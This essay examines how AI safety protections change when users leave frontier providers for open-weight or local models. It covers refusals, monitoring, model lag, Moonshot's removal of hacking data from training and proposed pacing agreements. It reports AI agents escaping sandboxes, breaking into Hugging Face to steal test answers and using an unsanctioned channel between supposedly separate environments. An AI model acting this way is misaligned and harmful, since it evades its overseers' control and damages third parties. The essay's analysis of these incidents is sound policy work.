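A model can refuse a harmful request. The company running it can monitor use for signs of abuse, ban an account, and fix a flaw after release. When something goes wrong, people can report it to the victims or the authorities, and a court can hold someone responsible. How much of this protection remains depends on where the user has moved.

| Safety function | Rival frontier provider | Privacy-protecting cloud service | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted or local model |
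|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Model's training plus the company's filters | Model's training, plus any filters inside the enclave | Model's training, plus any filters the host adds | Model's training only, which the user can undo |
| Misuse monitoring | Company can compare requests over time | Operator sees little beyond volume and payment | Host can do it, but may promise to store nothing | None, unless an organization monitors its own staff |
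| Account bans | Yes | Yes, but on little evidence | Yes, but other hosts offer the same model | Nobody can ban the user |
| Fixes after release | Reach everyone at once | Reach everyone at once | Reach the customers of hosts that update | Reach only users who install them |
| Incident reporting | Company holds the records | Operator holds few records | Host and developer each hold part | Depends on the user |
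| Legal accountability | One company | The operator, and perhaps the developer | Host, developer and user may blame one another | Mostly the user |

Suppose Victor uses ChatGPT to write fake messages from banks, and OpenAI bans him. If he moves to Claude, he will face similar refusals and monitoring, though Anthropic may not know why he left OpenAI. A privacy-protecting service may still refuse him, because refusals come largely from the model's training. But its operator can't see that he has asked for two hundred versions of the same message. Anthropic wanted to store its business customers' prompts to detect this kind of pattern. Consumer services could in principle adopt the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic have since built for business customers, and run the automated checks inside an enclave.

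A hosting company can ban Victor too, but he can often get the same model from another host. If he runs a model at home, there is no account to ban. A network of volunteers' computers would be almost as hard to police, since each volunteer can block him only from their own computer.

Some open-weight models also have weaker refusals even before anyone tampers with them. The US and UK government institutes that test AI models examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking during the tests.

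Self-hosting by a bank is much less worrying than the last column of the table may suggest. The bank can log what its staff ask and fire anyone who misuses the model, and it must answer to its regulators if something goes wrong. A person running a model on a laptop has no such supervision, although the police can still investigate them for what they do with it.

### How much risk ordinary users add

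Some argue that decentralization raises risk because nobody can recall published weights. People can also remove the model's safeguards, and the download doesn't include the filters a company runs around its own service. Once the files have spread, a developer loses much of its ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

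Amodei agreed with much of this in a July statement from Anthropic, but he opposed a ban on American businesses using open-weight models. He argued that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses, so a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers.

The same reasoning applies to people who leave ChatGPT after a scandal. A criminal who wants Kimi K3 can download it whether or not a million law-abiding people do the same. The added danger comes from people who would misuse an unguarded model but would not have looked for one. Suppose a million people move to local models, and 50 of them will at some point want help with a serious crime. If 20 of the 50 would have found an unguarded model anyway, the migration puts 30 more people beyond the reach of refusals and monitoring. Those 30 are probably the least determined of the 50, and most would be using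 a small model on a laptop.

Thirty people could still do a lot of damage with a capable enough model, so the risk depends on how capable the downloadable models are.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a broad index of ability. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

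The lag grows until someone publishes a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Earlier releases started between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek R1) behind.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3, 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo, December 3, 2026 | About 6 months |
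| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The average comes from Epoch AI, which ranks models on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of tasks models can handle, and concluded that open and closed models do about equally well on work that takes a person less than eight hours. The hacking figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is the most relevant to misuse. The US and UK tests also show a lag. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

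The lag gives defenders a head start. During those months, only companies that can monitor and ban users offer the newest abilities, and software makers can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers have a copy that nobody can switch off. The head start may be longer than these figures suggest, because the labs also have unreleased models. But it helps only those who use it, and even six months offers little protection if open models can already exploit flaws faster than users receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

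The models with the shortest lag are also the hardest to run privately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, so the model is too large for a home computer. People who leave a frontier provider for a model on their laptop get a much weaker one, which limits how useful it is to them and how much harm they could do with it. A criminal group with money can rent servers to run the larger models.

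### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a safeguard that comes with the weights

Moonshot AI tried to build a safeguard into K3.1 Pro that would stay with every copy. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Part of the skill came from security material in the general training data, and part from security tasks in the model's practice exercises.

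Moonshot removed both before the release and kept the ordinary coding work. It also trained a version with both left in to measure the difference. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each model had three attempts to exploit each one.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
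| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The last figure is from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The extra training raised the hacking score by 57.2 points, and the removal lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. The released model still scores more than twice as high as its predecessor.

That would look like a failure if Moonshot had wanted a harmless model, but it said only that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." By that measure it succeeded, because anyone could already download the DeepSeek model, which scored higher than the released K3.1 Pro. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest of these models and would have made a new level of skill available to everyone. The rule's weakness is that it allows open-weight models to become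 more dangerous every few months, as long as another model has already reached the same level.

Removing material from training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals gets all the knowledge the model still has. Teaching a model what was left out of its training takes data, computing power and skill, though Moonshot's scores don't measure how much of each an attacker would need. The removal doesn't seem to have ruined K3.1 Pro for ordinary programming. The model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

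Such safeguards matter most for local models, because everything else in the table's last column depends on the user's cooperation. Many local users dislike the safety filters on commercial models, and they may also be less annoyed by missing knowledge than by a model that lectures them or refuses a harmless request.

### Agreements among a few labs

Proposals to slow AI development depend on a small number of companies. Two appeared on November 30, 2026. One, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the labs. It would also let the government block risky training and limit how fast AI could be used to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

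The other was OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

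An agreement is easier to reach among five companies than fifty, but it becomes less effective when customers move to a developer outside it. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 64 days after a closed model reached the same level. If the labs ahead of it each waited 90 days between models and Moonshot did not, it could catch up within one or two rounds. This comparison is loose because Amodei's wait applies to using a model to build its successor, not to releasing it, and because the labs' best unreleased models are ahead of anything in Raschka's data. Amodei also believes Chinese companies stay close partly by training on the answers of American models, in which case slower progress at the frontier would slow them too.

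For this argument, whom users pay matters more than which model they run. A subscriber to Moonshot's own app helps pay for its next model, while someone who downloads K3.1 Pro and runs it on a rented server gives Moonshot no subscription income. A customer who leaves ChatGPT for a developer outside a pacing agreement therefore does more damage to the agreement than one who switches to a local model.

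Critics reply that these agreements would entrench the companies proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race produces bad outcomes but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei now asks for legislation, which partly answers the objection because a law would also bind his company. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his ideas met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The prospects for legislation may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected resistance from the White House.

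Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, which would work whichever destination users choose. Testing happens before anyone can download the weights, so it doesn't rely on monitoring or bans afterward. To be effective, it would have to cover Chinese developers, and Amodei thinks some cooperation with China is possible, at least on preventing biological weapons. Beijing has its own worries, and its draft export controls, published in October, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware.

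### How concentration raises risk

The control that lets a company repair a model for everyone also lets the company, or a government, restrict or weaken it for everyone. In June 2026, one US order made Fable 5 unavailable to every customer worldwide for 19 days. That same month, Anthropic had planned to weaken the model's help with some AI research without telling the people affected. Regulators can easily supervise a few large companies, but a government can pressure them just as easily, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. If hospitals, banks and software companies all depend on the same two or three models, one fault or order can affect all of them at once.

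Concentration also limits outside study. Anyone with the hardware can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. In August 2026 an outside group, Frontier Security, revealed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a configuration error to escape a closed test environment in the UK, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The model had gone online to look for a test's answers, and no direct harm resulted.

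Investigators can answer only some of their questions from a model's published weights. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants independent investigations of serious incidents to cover what the AI agent did, what safeguards were active, and whether a particular stage of training had taught it to misbehave. Outsiders can test how a downloaded model behaves, but they can't trace the behavior to its training without the training records. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with a full account of its training data.

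Amodei disputes the claim that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He worries most about biology, where an attack might take much less time to prepare than a defense, which could take years even in the best case. In software, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw in hours, so access to good models helps defenders more there. Open weights may therefore be better for some abilities and closed models for others, which is another reason to test each model before release instead of deciding for all of them in advance.

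### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI incident of 2026 combined several of these risks. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) says the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, the company had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off its usual filters. It kept the models in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but not browse the internet.

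The models found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied those packages and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems and took the solutions from its database. OpenAI concluded that the models had been fixated on solving the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside inquiry in which METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used an unsanctioned channel that week.

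Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had reported the break-in to the police but said it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. As with Kimi K3, the public first heard about the incident from someone other than the model's developer.

The investigation produced the best evidence so far that defenders can need open-weight models. Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Their safety filters blocked this because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords there. It advised other companies to have a capable model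 ready on their own machines before they need one, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Supporters of closed models can point out that after the break-in, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. If the company had already published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the copies people had downloaded. The break-in also showed how many people who run their own models rely on one website, Hugging Face, for the files. An attacker who altered a popular model there could have reached many private computers, though Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

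Legal accountability worked better than it would have with a model of unknown origin, because Hugging Face had a company to make demands of. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that Hugging Face had asked for $100 million of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies gave different accounts of how the attackers got in. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

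There is no good evidence that customers left OpenAI because of the break-in. Nobody has published figures showing a loss, and the attack had little to do with most people's reasons for using ChatGPT. Neither company reported that the attack had exposed users' conversations. In the inequality for leaving, the loss of trust T would have been small for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan lessons, even if the news alarmed them.

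Companies responded mostly by campaigning. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that dozens of them, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, formed an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defense. Many of the same companies had just signed the July letter against banning open-weight models. OpenAI and Google added their names later, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this campaign because everyone who runs a model needs chips. Hugging Face, the victim of the year's clearest security failure, moved closer to OpenAI, the company responsible, which gave it access to models with looser limits for security work.

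### Whether the threat of leaving makes labs safer

Customers can punish a company only for what they can see, such as a military contract, a new privacy policy or a model that suddenly refuses to help. They can't see how well a company isolates its test environments, and nobody outside OpenAI could have objected to the July test before it went wrong. So the threat of losing customers should make companies careful about visible things, whether or not those matter most for safety.

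Much of the evidence fits that prediction. OpenAI rewrote parts of its Pentagon contract within days of the backlash. But Anthropic gained users in the same week it dropped a safety pledge, which suggests most of those users did not judge the labs by their safety commitments.

The pressure can also work against safety. Security researchers consider leaving because of refusals, and business customers objected to the data storage that Anthropic wanted for detecting attacks. Anthropic kept the monitoring and had customers hold the stored text and receive the warnings. That may be a good compromise, but if a customer's own employee misuses the model, the customer may be the one who decides what to do about it.

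Amodei argues that competition can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top." In his main example, when Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests why employees have more influence than users. A researcher choosing between two labs knows far more about how each one works than a single ChatGPT subscriber does, and each lab wants the researcher far more than it wants any one subscriber.

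OpenAI's most burdensome known safety measures followed its own accidents, not a mass departure of customers. After the July break-in, it tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted slower work. In September, after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models at what it called "a real competitive cost." If that description is right, OpenAI expected to lose ground to rivals by pausing, so competition for customers discouraged such caution.

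Better information could change this. Amodei wants evaluators inside the labs, and METR is asking for independent investigations. Both would show customers some of what they can't see now. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could then ask which had lost control of a model in the past year and how long it took to notice. The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in was a limited start, because OpenAI chose the period it covered.
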